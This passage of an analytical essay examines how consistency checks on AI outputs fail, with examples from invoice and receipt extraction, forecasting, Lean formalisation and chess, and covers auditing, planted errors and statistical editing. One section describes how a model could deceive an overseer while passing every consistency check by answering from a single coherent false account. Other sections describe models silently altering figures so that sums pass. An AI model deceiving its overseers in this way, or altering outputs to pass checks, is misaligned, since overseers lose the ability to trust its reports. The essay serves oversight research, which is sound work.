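A consistency filter also rejects correct answers. In the finance test, 1,577 of the 2,378 answers it would reject were correct. These are only partly false alarms, because the check did find a real error in another of the model's answers.

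*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often consistent answers are wrong on questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

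The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they solved every group of variants at least once. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across both repeated tries and the variants in a group. The highest of these scores was 92.4 percent, by GPT-6.2 Astra according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

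Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 percent of the time. The choice of questions also matters. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their set contains more questions that models get wrong than ordinary use would.

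The best models don't make these errors consistently. They can find the right answer but sometimes don't, so asking again will often expose the mistake and can also correct it. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time. Errors probably aren't independent for questions about pictures, which produced 73 percent of the wrong answers, because a model may misread the same detail each time. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

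Ding's data also show that agreement is useful for deciding when to stop drawing answers. In a simulation, stopping as soon as the answers clearly agreed took about 20 answers per question on average, instead of 50, and didn't change the share of wrong results. Agreement correctly indicated that more answers would not change the outcome, but 60 percent of those outcomes were wrong.

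## Which kinds of error pass every check?

Some wrong outputs pass a check because the arithmetic happens to work, for example when two errors cancel or software drops every decimal separator. Others would pass even the most carefully written rules, because they are as consistent as the right output. Detecting the second kind requires evidence from outside the output, and which evidence helps depends on why the checks missed the error.

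### Values that no rule mentions

Suppose the software reads every amount on the example invoice correctly but reads the invoice number 1047 as 1041. All three arithmetic rules still hold. If the supplier later sends a second copy and the software reads the number correctly, the records will show two different invoices, and the firm may pay both.

Tests of arithmetic checks can leave out such fields. The only fields Hemmer and colleagues extracted from receipts were amounts, item names and one count, so their figures for missed errors don't cover the seller, the date or the receipt number.

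These fields are often hard to read. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on receipts, tickets and hotel bills, and analysed two models' errors in detail. Both made more errors on the invoice number than on any other field. They confused digits such as 1 and 7, and when a receipt had no number, Gemini 3 Pro often made one up. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives more examples of errors that checking sums would not catch, including a changed year in a contract and a headline in which a 42 percent increase became 43 percent.

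Arithmetic rules may cover the fields where models make the fewest errors. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, the best local model got 97.3 percent of dates and 92.7 percent of numbers right, but did worse on free text and categories.

Forecasting has the same gap, since coherence checks compare only the probabilities, not the reasons for them. A forecaster can cite a poll that never took place and still give coherent probabilities. To catch the error, somebody has to look up the poll, just as a clerk has to look up an invoice number in the supplier's records.

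### Right value, wrong role

Company accounts usually print last year's figures next to this year's. Suppose a firm had revenue of 900, costs of 700 and a profit of 200 this year, and 800, 650 and 150 last year. If the software takes only the revenue from the wrong column, it breaks the rule that revenue minus costs equals profit, because 800 minus 700 is not 200. But the rule holds if all three figures come from the wrong column, because last year's accounts were consistent too. A verbatim filter also misses this error, since all three numbers are on the page.

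The same thing happens when software swaps the buyer and the seller, or puts a date in the wrong field. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a pay slip doesn't state when the pay period started, and the model gives the payment date as the start date. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes swapped column headers as a critical error because they can mislead a reader.

How often this happens depends heavily on the extraction method. *ConstructCIE* (2026) reports on models that extract the causes of construction accidents from written accounts. With one method, 18 to 19 percent of two Qwen models' errors were correct passages put in the wrong category. With another, the share was only 6 to 7 percent.

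A second model may not notice the mistake. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) deliberately swapped columns and rows in data from ten documents and had a language model check the result. The model reported none of the 40 misplaced entries and gave page numbers to support them. It may have checked only whether each value appeared somewhere in the documents.

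In an extreme version of this error, a chess program would pick good moves but report every score from the opponent's side, so that 0.4 becomes −0.4. Every score except zero would be wrong, yet the program would pass all four rules that Fluri and colleagues used, because the sign changes on both sides of each comparison. A position one move from checkmate would expose the fault, because the winning side is obvious.

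For documents, the evidence is the label next to the value and its place on the page. That may be partly why position mattered so much in the system at OCBC, the Singapore bank. Comparing the extracted figures with last year's published accounts would also expose the wrong column, because they would match exactly.

### Omissions that leave the rest balanced

A dropped line passes the sum rule if a program recomputes the totals, but some omissions pass even when the software reads every total from the page. Suppose an invoice lists a lamp at 45.00 and a credit of 45.00 for its return. If the software misses both lines, the remaining lines still add up to the printed subtotal. The amount due is right, but the firm's records show neither the purchase nor the return.

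Many lists have no total to check against. A hospital discharge summary, for example, doesn't state how many diagnoses it contains, so a count can't reveal that one is missing. When clinicians checked the data in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which come from such summaries, the most common errors were omissions (231) and wrong attributes, such as a wrong dosage (157).

Validation rules remove invented or malformed values much more effectively than they restore missing ones. *ArticleMiner* (2026) describes a system that extracts measurements from scientific papers and validates them against a fixed scheme. On one dataset, the same model with only a few examples in its prompt made 2,697 errors, of which 75.5 percent were omissions. The full system made 1,721, of which 92.1 percent were omissions. Omissions fell by about a fifth, from roughly 2,040 to 1,590, while all other errors fell by about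 four fifths, from roughly 660 to 140. On two other datasets, however, more than half of the system's errors were values it should not have extracted.

All such counts depend on the reference answers. *EviStreams* (2026) examined 1,003 discrepancies between a model's output and reference data from medical studies. Only 30 percent were real errors by the model, and about two thirds came from faulty reference answers, ambiguity, differing conventions or the scoring. Omissions and values assigned to the wrong context were both common among the real errors.

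A model might summarise a legal case and leave out the defendant's alibi. If it then answers every question from its summary, the answers will agree with one another. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the source instead of the output, for example by marking everything in the source that the output accounts for and reading what is left.

### Faithful readings of a false source

A forger can make the figures on an invoice add up. As with the supplier who ships 3 items and bills for 4, the invoice can satisfy every rule and the software can read every digit correctly while the buyer pays too much.

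If a supplier's record contains false figures, a more careful reader or a second reader would still report those figures. The buyer needs a record that the supplier didn't write, such as a count by its own warehouse. Similarly, a forecaster's predictions may be consistent with one another because they all rely on the same fabricated news report, so somebody has to trace the report to its origin.

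### Silent repair

When the figures in a document don't add up, an accurate extraction breaks the sum rule. A model can pass the check by changing a figure to make the sum work, without reporting the change. *The $100 invoice that broke 4 extraction APIs* (Karki, 2026) describes a test invoice whose subtotal is $100 too high. The table compares the printed figures with an altered version that raises the travel costs by $100 to match the subtotal.

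| | Faithful reading | Altered reading |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 3,200.00 | 3,200.00 |
| Travel | 1,550.00 | 1,650.00 |
| Equipment rental | 890.00 | 890.00 |
| Stated subtotal | 5,740.00 | 5,740.00 |
| Tax at 8 percent | 459.20 | 459.20 |
| Total due | 6,199.20 | 6,199.20 |
| Actual sum of the lines | 5,640.00 (fails) | 5,740.00 (passes) |

The check rejects the correct reading and accepts the wrong one. With the faithful reading, the buyer learns of an overcharge of 108.00, including tax. With the altered one, the buyer pays it, and the record contains no trace of the supplier's mistake. All the extraction tools that Karki tested returned the printed figures, so models don't always make such repairs. (Karki doesn't name the tools, and the article promotes a product that checks the sums.)

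But models do sometimes make such errors. For example, a deduction of 660.50 became 560.50 on Shu and colleagues' pay slip. Wang and colleagues observed that models, particularly Gemini 3 Pro, occasionally changed the price of a line or invented a tax item to make the lines match the total, but they don't report how often. For sums with extra conditions, Shu and colleagues found a fabricated value or a wrong formula in 5 percent of their own system's answers and in as many as 30 percent of simpler systems' answers, but an unknown share of these errors came from repairs.

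The numbers alone can't show whether a repair is justified. *TableVision* (2026), which deals with historical tables, proves that a single wrong digit in a column puts the sum off by an amount with exactly one nonzero digit. The gap of 100.00 on Karki's invoice fits this pattern. The proof covers misprints as well as misreadings, so the gap is the same as if the software had misread a 6 as a 5 in the travel costs.

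A repair does little harm if it is recorded. In two doubtful cells, *TableVision* used the number that fit the printed total and related columns, although the printed digits looked more like a different number. It reports both cases, so a reader who disagrees can change them back.

Models also repair words. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 systems transcribed printed pages on which some words had their inner letters scrambled. When olmOCR-2-7B got a scrambled English word wrong, 59 percent of the time it had restored the original word. The share was 27 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. It was also zero for traditional text-recognition programs, which have no language model to suggest a likelier word. Repairs can also be inconsistent. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), one model transcribing historical Uruguayan documents corrected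 the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was.

Comparing a model's output with a traditional program's is therefore a good way to catch silent repair. Hemmer and colleagues' verbatim filter does this with docTR, one of the traditional programs in Lee and colleagues' test. The filter would be much less useful if somebody replaced docTR with a newer reader that makes the same repairs as the model.

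A model can silently repair its forecasts too, which may have happened when Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions about a stock in one prompt. If a model would give an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 when asked separately, the two add up to more than 1, which is a sign that it has overlooked something. If it is asked for both in one prompt, it may write 0.5 for each, hiding a conflict that separate questions would reveal.

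### A misread question

If every answer rests on the same misunderstanding, comparing the answers won't reveal it. Wang and colleagues found that models often take an ambiguous dollar sign to mean US dollars, even when the seller's address is in Canada or Australia. Several models may then agree that a Toronto shop is owed 181.20 US dollars, and the amounts will still add up. A question can also contain a false premise. If a clerk asks when the fourth item arrived, and it never did, rewording the question won't expose the error as long as each version assumes that the item arrived.

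Errors can pass even the strictest checks, such as those used in formal mathematics. Mathematicians translate a theorem into a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step of the proof. This guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem.

*FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of faulty translations into Lean. In one problem, the first five terms of an arithmetic series add up to 70 and the first ten to 210. The terms have the form a + kd, where k counts up from 0. A misplaced bracket in the Lean version left kd outside the sum, so the conditions became 5a + kd = 70 and 10a + kd = 210, with k as an arbitrary number. The first term should be 8.4, but in the Lean version it is 28.

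Another exercise concerns two permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects) that move no object in common and that, carried out one after the other, put everything back where it was. The Lean version instead requires exactly one of the two to move each object. That is impossible, because if one permutation undoes the other, both move the same objects. Any conclusion follows from impossible assumptions, so the theorem is true but has no mathematical content.

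A translation error that makes a theorem's assumptions impossible to satisfy is more dangerous than one that makes the theorem false. If the theorem is false, nobody can prove it, and the failure may lead someone to recheck the statement. But impossible assumptions make the proof easy, so the result enters the library with a valid certificate and later proofs can build on it.

To see how common faulty translations are, Zhao and colleagues re-examined 150 Lean statements that experts had labelled as faithful. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the statements without seeing the labels, and the researchers confirmed each decision.

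| Relation to the original text | Statements |
|---|---|
| Says the same, apart from obvious conversions | 94 |
| Equivalent, but only by way of an argument | 36 |
| Relies on a reading or assumption that the text doesn't state | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues count the last three groups, 56 statements in all, as inconsistent with the text, which is a strict standard. The 36 equivalent statements are harmless if somebody supplies the missing argument, and some of the 12 only include an assumption that the source textbook makes throughout. The 8 that aren't equivalent are 5 percent of the total, which is still a lot for statements that experts had already approved.

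Asking a model whether a translation is faithful catches only some of the errors. Under the strict standard, 206 of the 300 statements in the full test were inconsistent, and a model that judged each statement as a whole missed 75 of them. Zhao and colleagues' method missed 46. It splits the original and the translation into objects, assumptions and conclusions, and has a model pair them up. A program then grades the whole statement by its worst pair, and counts any part of the original without a partner as an omission. The method costs about twenty times as much as the whole-statement judgment and raised 10 false alarms, while the simpler approach raised none. The strict standard also favors the method, which was designed around it.

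Even a comparison of parts can miss a difference in meaning. In an exercise about matrices, the textbook's "ideal" means a two-sided ideal, while Lean's "Ideal" means a left ideal, a weaker notion. The method's own record contained evidence of this difference, but the method accepted the statement because no step required it to compare the definitions.

Generating more translations until one passes makes it more likely that a faulty one will get through, as it did with receipts. In *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a small model rejected 79.7 percent of deliberately faulty translations of undergraduate problems. At that rate, it would reject eight faulty translations in a row only 16 percent of the time.

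Simple tests can add evidence. Trying to write down two permutations that satisfy the faulty assumptions would have shown that no such pair exists, and working the series problem by hand would have exposed the first term of 28.

### Deception that stays consistent

The errors so far are unintentional, but a model could also give false answers deliberately. For example, a model that keeps a firm's books could hide a payment by leaving it out of the ledger, the monthly summary and every later answer. Some people hope that consistency checks would expose this, because lies are harder to keep consistent than the truth. Someone telling the truth can answer each question from the facts, which don't contradict one another, while a liar has to work out what each lie implies for every other answer and is more likely to slip as the questions increase.

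Suppose a model estimates that a pump has a 20 percent chance of failing this winter, but reports 5 percent. The overseer asks about related events. If the model answers these honestly, it gives a 40 percent chance of hard frost, a 44 percent chance of failure if there is hard frost, and a 4 percent chance otherwise. These imply

0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.20,

which contradicts the reported 5 percent.

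But a capable model doesn't have to invent each lie separately. It can answer every question as if the pump had a heater. The chances of failure might then be 8 percent with hard frost and 3 percent without, and

0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.05.

Now every check passes. The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to answer from a single false account. It may not be hard for a model that answers hypothetical questions well, since "What would the risk be if the pump had a heater?" is an ordinary hypothetical question. The truth keeps its advantage only where the overseer can compare the account with facts that the model doesn't control. A maintenance record showing that the pump has no heater would expose the lie, and each further such record rules out more false accounts.

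Recent experiments provide only indirect evidence on this. Models still often contradict themselves when asked related questions separately, so a lying model might well do the same. But they also contradict themselves in ordinary forecasting, where they have no apparent reason to lie, so a contradiction is poor evidence of a lie, even though it is good evidence of an error.

Separate questioning may also work less well on models than on people. Two human suspects have to agree on the details of a false story in advance, but copies of one model might invent the same details independently, just as models often repeat the same wrong answer. None of these experiments tested deliberate deception. To test it directly, researchers could instruct some copies of a model to hide a fact, have questioners who don't know which copies are lying examine each one separately, and compare how often the honest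 and dishonest copies contradict themselves.

The table sets out each kind of error with the evidence that would expose it.

| Kind of error | In documents | In tasks that are hard to judge | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value that no rule mentions | Invoice 1047 becomes 1041 | A forecaster cites a poll that never took place | The supplier's records; a search for the poll |
| Right value, wrong role | All figures come from last year's column | A chess program reports the opponent's score | Labels and position on the page; a position with an obvious winner |
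| Balanced omission | A purchase and its refund both disappear | A case summary leaves out an alibi | Reading the parts of the source that the output doesn't account for |
| False source | A supplier bills for 4 items after shipping 3 | Every forecast relies on a fabricated report | A record that the forger didn't write |
| Silent repair | Travel costs rise by 100 to fit the subtotal | A model adjusts probabilities only to make them add up | A separate character-by-character reading; separate questions |
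| Misread question | Canadian dollars become US dollars | A Lean theorem has impossible assumptions | The seller's address; a part-by-part comparison and a worked example |
| Consistent deception | A bookkeeping model hides a payment everywhere | A model answers as if a pump had a heater | Bank statements, maintenance records and outcomes |

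## What does a pass or a failure tell the overseer, and what should follow?

The chance that an output is wrong after it passes or fails a check depends on the check and on how many outputs were wrong to begin with. Hemmer and colleagues' fine-tuned model made errors on 26 of every 100 CORD receipts. The checks rejected 12 of those 26 outputs and 3 of the 74 correct ones. So 12 of the 15 rejected outputs were wrong (80 percent), as were 14 of the 85 accepted ones (16.5 percent).

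Bayes' rule gives these percentages for any mix of right and wrong outputs. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects, and f the share of right outputs that it rejects. The chance of an error is

es / (es + (1 − e)f) after a failure, and
e(1 − s) / (e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)) after a pass.

On CORD, s is 12/26, or about 0.46, and f is 3/74, or about 0.04. Suppose a firm has a better model that gets 2 percent of receipts wrong, and s and f stay the same. Of 10,000 receipts, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right. The check rejects about 92 of the wrong ones and 397 of the right ones, so most of the receipts it rejects are now right.

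| Wrong before the check | Wrong after a failure | Wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 80% | 16.5% |
| 2% | 19% | 1.1% |

In both rows, a failure multiplies the odds of an error by s/f, about 11, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), about 0.56. These two numbers describe the check itself, but the percentages in the table also depend on the model, so they can make a poor check look good. On SROIE, about 90 percent of the rejected receipts were wrong, a higher share than on CORD. But 83 percent of all SROIE readings were wrong, so a failure only about doubled the odds of an error.

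If a rule never rejects a correct output, f is zero and a failure always means an error, however rare errors are. The base rate of errors matters for soft rules and for rules like those on receipts, where a correct reading can fail because the shop added wrongly.

The assumption that the check performs as before is doubtful. False alarms caused by shops' own addition mistakes would continue, because a better model doesn't prevent those mistakes. If the better model mainly avoids the random slips that break a sum, the remaining errors will be those that satisfy every rule, and s will fall.

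Whether these results should change what the firm does depends on costs. Suppose a person can review a receipt for 2 euros and always finds any error, and a missed error costs 20 euros on average. Then a review is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 10 percent. With the weaker model, even the accepted receipts are wrong 16.5 percent of the time, so the firm should review every receipt, whatever the check's result. With the better model, it should review only the receipts that the check rejects.

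### Finding the faulty value

To find the value that broke a rule, statistical offices usually apply the Fellegi–Holt principle of changing as few values as possible. Fellegi and Holt (1976) justified it in *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation* partly because errors are rare and partly because it preserves as much of the original data as possible.

In one example, a census record describes a person under 15 who is married and is the spouse of the head of the household. One rule says that nobody under 15 can ever have been married. Another says that a spouse must be married now. The record breaks only the first of these rules, but changing the marital status alone can't repair it, because "single" conflicts with "spouse" and "divorced" conflicts with both the age and "spouse". Together, the two rules imply a third, that nobody under 15 can be a spouse, and the record breaks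 that one too. Age is the only field that appears in both broken rules, so it is the only field that can be changed alone to repair the record.

Fellegi and Holt proved that this works in general. Once a program has written out all the implied rules, it can repair a record by changing any set of fields that includes at least one field from every broken rule. It then only has to find the smallest such set.

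The smallest set can still be wrong. Suppose the person is really a 12-year-old daughter, and a clerk copied both "married" and "spouse" from her mother's line. The program would change her age, the only correct answer of the three.

The principle also fails on Karki's test invoice. The supplier made one mistake, setting the subtotal 100 too high, but the tax and the total due are also wrong because they are calculated from the subtotal. Correcting the invoice therefore takes three changes, while raising the travel costs by 100 takes only one. A program that follows the principle would raise one of the lines, and could produce the altered reading that hides the overcharge.

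Swapped values cause the same trouble. *A MIP approach for a generalised data editing problem* (Daalmans and Scholtus, 2018) gives the example of a record with the values 5, 15 and 10, where the first two should add up to the third. If the firm swapped the last two, the correct record is 5, 10 and 15. But changing 15 to 5, or 10 to 20, repairs the sum with one change instead of two. When several solutions are equally small, the program picks one at random.

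To see how often the principle goes wrong, Daalmans and Scholtus took 1,080 business-survey records that satisfied every rule and planted up to five errors in each. In 59 percent of the records, the program marked every planted error and nothing else. Overall, it missed 27 percent of the wrong values and marked 0.4 percent of the correct ones. When swaps, sign errors and amounts moved between two fields were three times as likely as other errors, it got 42 percent of the records right. This rose to 57 percent when the program could count each of these errors as a single correction, with weights based on how common they were. These figures probably overstate the program's accuracy, because the errors were planted only where at least one of the affected values appeared in two or more rules.

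In a smaller simulation in *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, the principle picked the wrong values in 24 percent of records, even though each record had only five.

Despite this, most automatic correction in official statistics still follows the principle, according to the same article. Offices nearly always combine it with selective editing, in which people handle the errors that would affect the published figures most. In a current version, described in Statistics Canada's *Banff user guide*, one program selects the fewest values to change and others fill in new ones, for instance by copying them from a similar record that passes the checks. Italy's statistical office, Istat, describes the principle in *Banff* as suitable for random errors. Confusing thousands with units isn't a random error, so offices try to correct such mistakes first.

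Scholtus adds in *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits* that the principle treats every rule as hard. If a firm really has ten times last year's turnover per employee, the method would then discard one of its correct figures. For an overseer of an AI system, the safest use of the method is to decide which value to look at first.

### Review, retry, set aside or repair

When a record fails, Fellegi and Holt list five options. The office can look at the original form, ask the respondent again, have clerks correct the data by fixed rules, have a computer do it, or drop the record. They recommend going back to the form or the respondent whenever feasible, to avoid "manufacturing" data. When the office can only apply fixed rules, they prefer the computer, because it applies the rules consistently, while clerks' corrections often break other rules.

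A firm that reads receipts has similar options, and the table shows how they would affect 100 CORD receipts. The last row is an invented case in which a program forces every equation to hold. The program corrects half of the 12 errors, but it also spoils the 3 correct readings that had failed, because it can only make them pass by changing them.

| What happens to the 15 rejected receipts | Right and in use | Wrong and in use | Set aside |
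|---|---|---|---|
| The firm uses them anyway | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| The firm sets them aside | 71 | 14 | 15 |
| A reviewer corrects every error | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| A program repairs them | 77 | 23 | 0 |

Human review gives the best result, but it takes 15 looks at a page. Reviewers can also find errors that no rule covers. In 365 Dutch business records, human editors made 116 swaps or transfers of kinds that the automatic method never made. Daalmans and Scholtus attribute this mainly to the lack of a rule connecting the values. An editor who knows from the rest of the form that a firm doesn't trade in goods can see that its purchases are in the wrong box. But reviewers also make mistakes, as the experts did when they approved faulty Lean translations, and they may read the page less carefully if they have already seen the software's answer.

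Setting failed outputs aside is safe if the firm can wait, but statistics calculated from the remaining outputs can be misleading. Fellegi and Holt point out that dropping failed records amounts to assuming that they resemble the others. Long, crumpled receipts probably fail more often than short, clean ones, so the average spending on the accepted receipts may be too low. A firm can also set aside single values instead of whole documents. The workflow in *Find errors in data*, a guide to a free program that applies the Fellegi–Holt principle, blanks suspect values before anything replaces them.

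Retrying is the easiest response to a failure, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model can't read a certain kind of receipt at all, but 30 percent of its wrong answers happen to satisfy the rules. If the model gets eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁸, so the check accepts about 94 percent of these receipts instead of 30, although the model reads them no better. This probably explains much of what happened when Pixtral got 16 attempts and the number of accepted receipts almost doubled while the number of correct ones hardly increased.

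Even when a model's mistakes vary and retrying helps, the firm should record how many attempts the model made, because a pass on the first attempt is stronger evidence than a pass on the sixteenth.

In the table, repair does little better than using the rejected receipts anyway. It also leaves 100 receipts that all satisfy the rules, so nobody knows which ones to open. This matters less to statisticians because they publish totals and averages. A value borrowed from a similar firm may keep an industry's average about right, but it is no basis for paying a bill.

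### A repair that erases the evidence

A small free software package, *proofmark*, checks and repairs the structured output of language models. In its main example, a model drafts a budget of 1,000 euros for three days in Lisbon. It puts 500 into lodging, 300 into food and 150 into contingencies, which makes 950. The function `rebalance_to_total` adds the missing 50 to contingencies. This does no harm, because the budget is a plan, and whoever set up the program decided that contingencies should absorb any difference.

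On an invoice, the same function could do a lot of harm. Suppose the software misses the second line of the example invoice but reads the subtotal of 151.00 from the page. The remaining line is 120.00, so the sum rule fails by 31.00, the amount of the missing line. If a program then calls rebalance_to_total, the line becomes 151.00 and the sum rule holds, which removes the difference that showed a line was missing. Only another rule, such as quantity times unit price, could still expose the mistake.

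The package's documentation warns that correcting evidence in this way "erases the only signal that extraction went wrong". It advises developers to recalculate only values that follow from others, and to check printed values such as a subtotal without overwriting them. It gives the line total, quantity times unit price, as an example of a value that is safe to recalculate. But this isn't safe when the invoice prints line totals, because those are evidence too. If the software reads 4 items at 30.00 as 3 items, the printed total of 120.00 shows that the mistake is on that line. If the software overwrites that total with 90.00, the discrepancy appears only at the subtotal, where it could have come from any line.

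A blank field can hide an error in another field. Daalmans and Scholtus note that if one value in a sum is missing, the Fellegi–Holt principle tends to flag no other value as wrong, because the program has to fill the blank anyway and can pick whatever number makes the sum work. If an invoice's tax field is blank and the software has misread the gross total, the program may fill in a tax amount that fits the misreading, unless the tax rate rules it out.

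Some repairs are unavoidable, so they should be recorded. After rebalancing the Lisbon budget, *proofmark* marks the result as "normalized" instead of "OK", which helps if the next program reads the mark. Statistics Canada keeps a more detailed log. When Banff selects a value for correction, it stores the current value, then the corrected value with a code for the method. An analyst can later find out why, how and when a number changed.

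### Auditing the passes

An overseer can estimate how many errors passed the checks by drawing a random sample of accepted outputs and having someone find the right answers. Reviewing only the failures can't provide this estimate. If a share p of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent when p = 0.01. So if an audit of 300 finds no errors, the upper limit for p, at 95 percent confidence, is about 1 percent. For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 outputs with no errors.

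An audit can show that a check is bad much faster than it can show that one is good. With 16.5 percent of accepted CORD receipts wrong, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error 97 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend auditing a small labelled sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. In their finance test, 5.8 percent of the accepted answers were wrong, so a random sample of 50 would include an error about 95 percent of the time. They also want developers to publish the error rate among accepted answers, since a high consistency score alone can hide it.

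The calculation assumes that the sample is random, the auditor finds every error, and later outputs resemble the earlier ones. If the auditor finds only 80 percent of errors, the limit rises from 1 to 1.25 percent. A new model or supplier makes the old audit unreliable. The outputs in the sample must also be independent, so 300 invoices from one supplier's template may provide little more evidence than a few would.

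### Planting errors

A tester can also plant errors in outputs known to be right and count how many the check catches. The tester can then use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the check missed. If the check catches 46 percent of the planted errors and has found 12 real ones, there were probably about 12 / 0.46 = 26 real errors, of which it missed 14. On CORD, this estimate would be correct.

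A test with planted errors is accurate only if those errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If a tester changes a single amount on each invoice, the three arithmetic rules catch every planted error, and the tester will conclude that nothing gets through, even though dropped lines and lost decimal separators still pass. The mixture of errors made a large difference in Daalmans and Scholtus's experiment, where the same program failed on 41 percent of records with one mixture and 58 percent with another. However, the experiment measured whether the program found the faulty values, not whether it detected a problem.

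The best errors to plant are therefore copies of real ones, and audits are a good source. An overseer who finds a purchase and its refund missing from one invoice can delete similar pairs from a hundred others. Planted errors also test human reviewers, as long as the reviewers don't know which documents contain them and someone removes the errors afterwards.

### Comparing two checks

If two checks have run on the same outputs, the overseer can use the overlap in the errors they found to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

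Suppose one check finds 40 errors and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first check found 20 of the second check's 30 errors, which suggests that it finds two thirds of all errors. If its 40 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. In general, the estimate is

(errors found by one check × errors found by the other) / errors found by both,

here 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the checks have found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. This is a rough figure even under ideal conditions. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the total by ten.

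The method assumes that every failure it counts is a real error, so somebody has to remove the false alarms first. It also assumes that the checks work independently and that each error is about equally easy to find. If both checks find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the same invoices contain another 40 errors in invoice numbers, which neither check examines. The estimate is still 60, although the true number is 100. Checks that look for different kinds of error overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. An arithmetic check and a date check may find no errors in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

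Independence is especially doubtful when both checks rely on language models. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong on the same finance questions far more often than chance would predict, so errors that get past a consistency check on one model will often get past the same check on the other. Capture–recapture would then usually underestimate the number of errors, so a low estimate shouldn't reassure the overseer much, although a high one can still show that there is a problem.

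### When there is no page to look at

All of this is easier with documents because a person can usually read the page to establish the ground truth about what it says. Reading takes time and can't show whether the supplier told the truth, but it lets an overseer measure e, s and f, find the faulty value, and audit the passes.

When a model is stronger than its judges, often nobody can do any of these things. A broken hard rule still proves that there is an error. But if a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the overseer has nowhere to look up the right probability. The overseer may therefore have to act without learning which answer was wrong.

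One response to a failed check is to withhold trust from the answers involved. When Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and then dropped its estimate to zero after its own recommended move, a person watching had good reason to reject that move, even without knowing a better one. The person could also let the program search longer. Unlike retrying until an answer passes, a deeper search adds information because it examines more of the game. Withholding trust is practical only if the overseer can do something else in the meantime, such as hold a payment or ask the model for a safer plan. Fellegi and Holt's warning about dropped records also applies here. Models probably contradict themselves more on hard questions, so a model's record on the questions that remain will look better than its record overall.

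An overseer can also measure the miss rate on easier cases, where the right answers are known. Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, so a tester can count how often a program's score is wrong there even though it passes every consistency check. But the miss rate may not be the same on a full board. In the finance exams, 48 percent of the models' errors were consistent on the easier CFA exam and 58 percent on the harder one, so an overseer who had calibrated the filter on the easier exam would have expected too few misses on the harder one. The gap could be much wider between questions that people can answer and questions that they can't.

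Planted errors also lose some of their value here, because the tester may not know that the planted answer is wrong. Changing a forecast from 0.30 to 0.60 may improve it, whereas changing an amount on a verified receipt makes it wrong. The test still shows whether the checks detect a change to one answer in a set, but a model's real mistakes may affect all its answers together. Planting errors in problems with known solutions is more informative, but it again raises the question of whether easy cases resemble hard ones.

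An overseer can store every forecast with the results of its checks and, once the outcomes are known, compare the Brier scores of forecasts that passed with those that failed. This takes many questions, and it can't help with a decision that must be made before the outcome is known.

Firms that process documents could borrow some methods from people who test stronger models. One is to extract the lines and the totals in separate requests, so that the model can't adjust a line to fit a total it hasn't seen. Another is to change the input in ways that shouldn't matter, such as enlarging the page or cropping it to a single table, and check whether the numbers stay the same. Firms could also deliberately search for layouts that make the software fail, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions.

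People who oversee stronger models could learn from statistical offices to spend scarce expert time on the errors that would matter most. They could also borrow the Fellegi–Holt principle of changing as few values as possible to make a record consistent. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.50, the same event in other words 0.40, and its negation 0.60. Changing the 0.50 to 0.40 makes all three agree, while keeping the 0.50 means changing both of the others, so the first forecast is the natural one to examine. This is weaker evidence than it would be on a survey form, because Fellegi and Holt's argument depends on errors being rare, and o1-mini broke the negation rule on more than half of its pairs.

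Keeping a log may be the most useful practice to copy. A program that makes forecasts coherent replaces a contradictory pair of forecasts with a pair that passes the check. If it stores only the new pair, later readers cannot tell that the model contradicted itself.

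## What happens when a model is trained to pass the checks?

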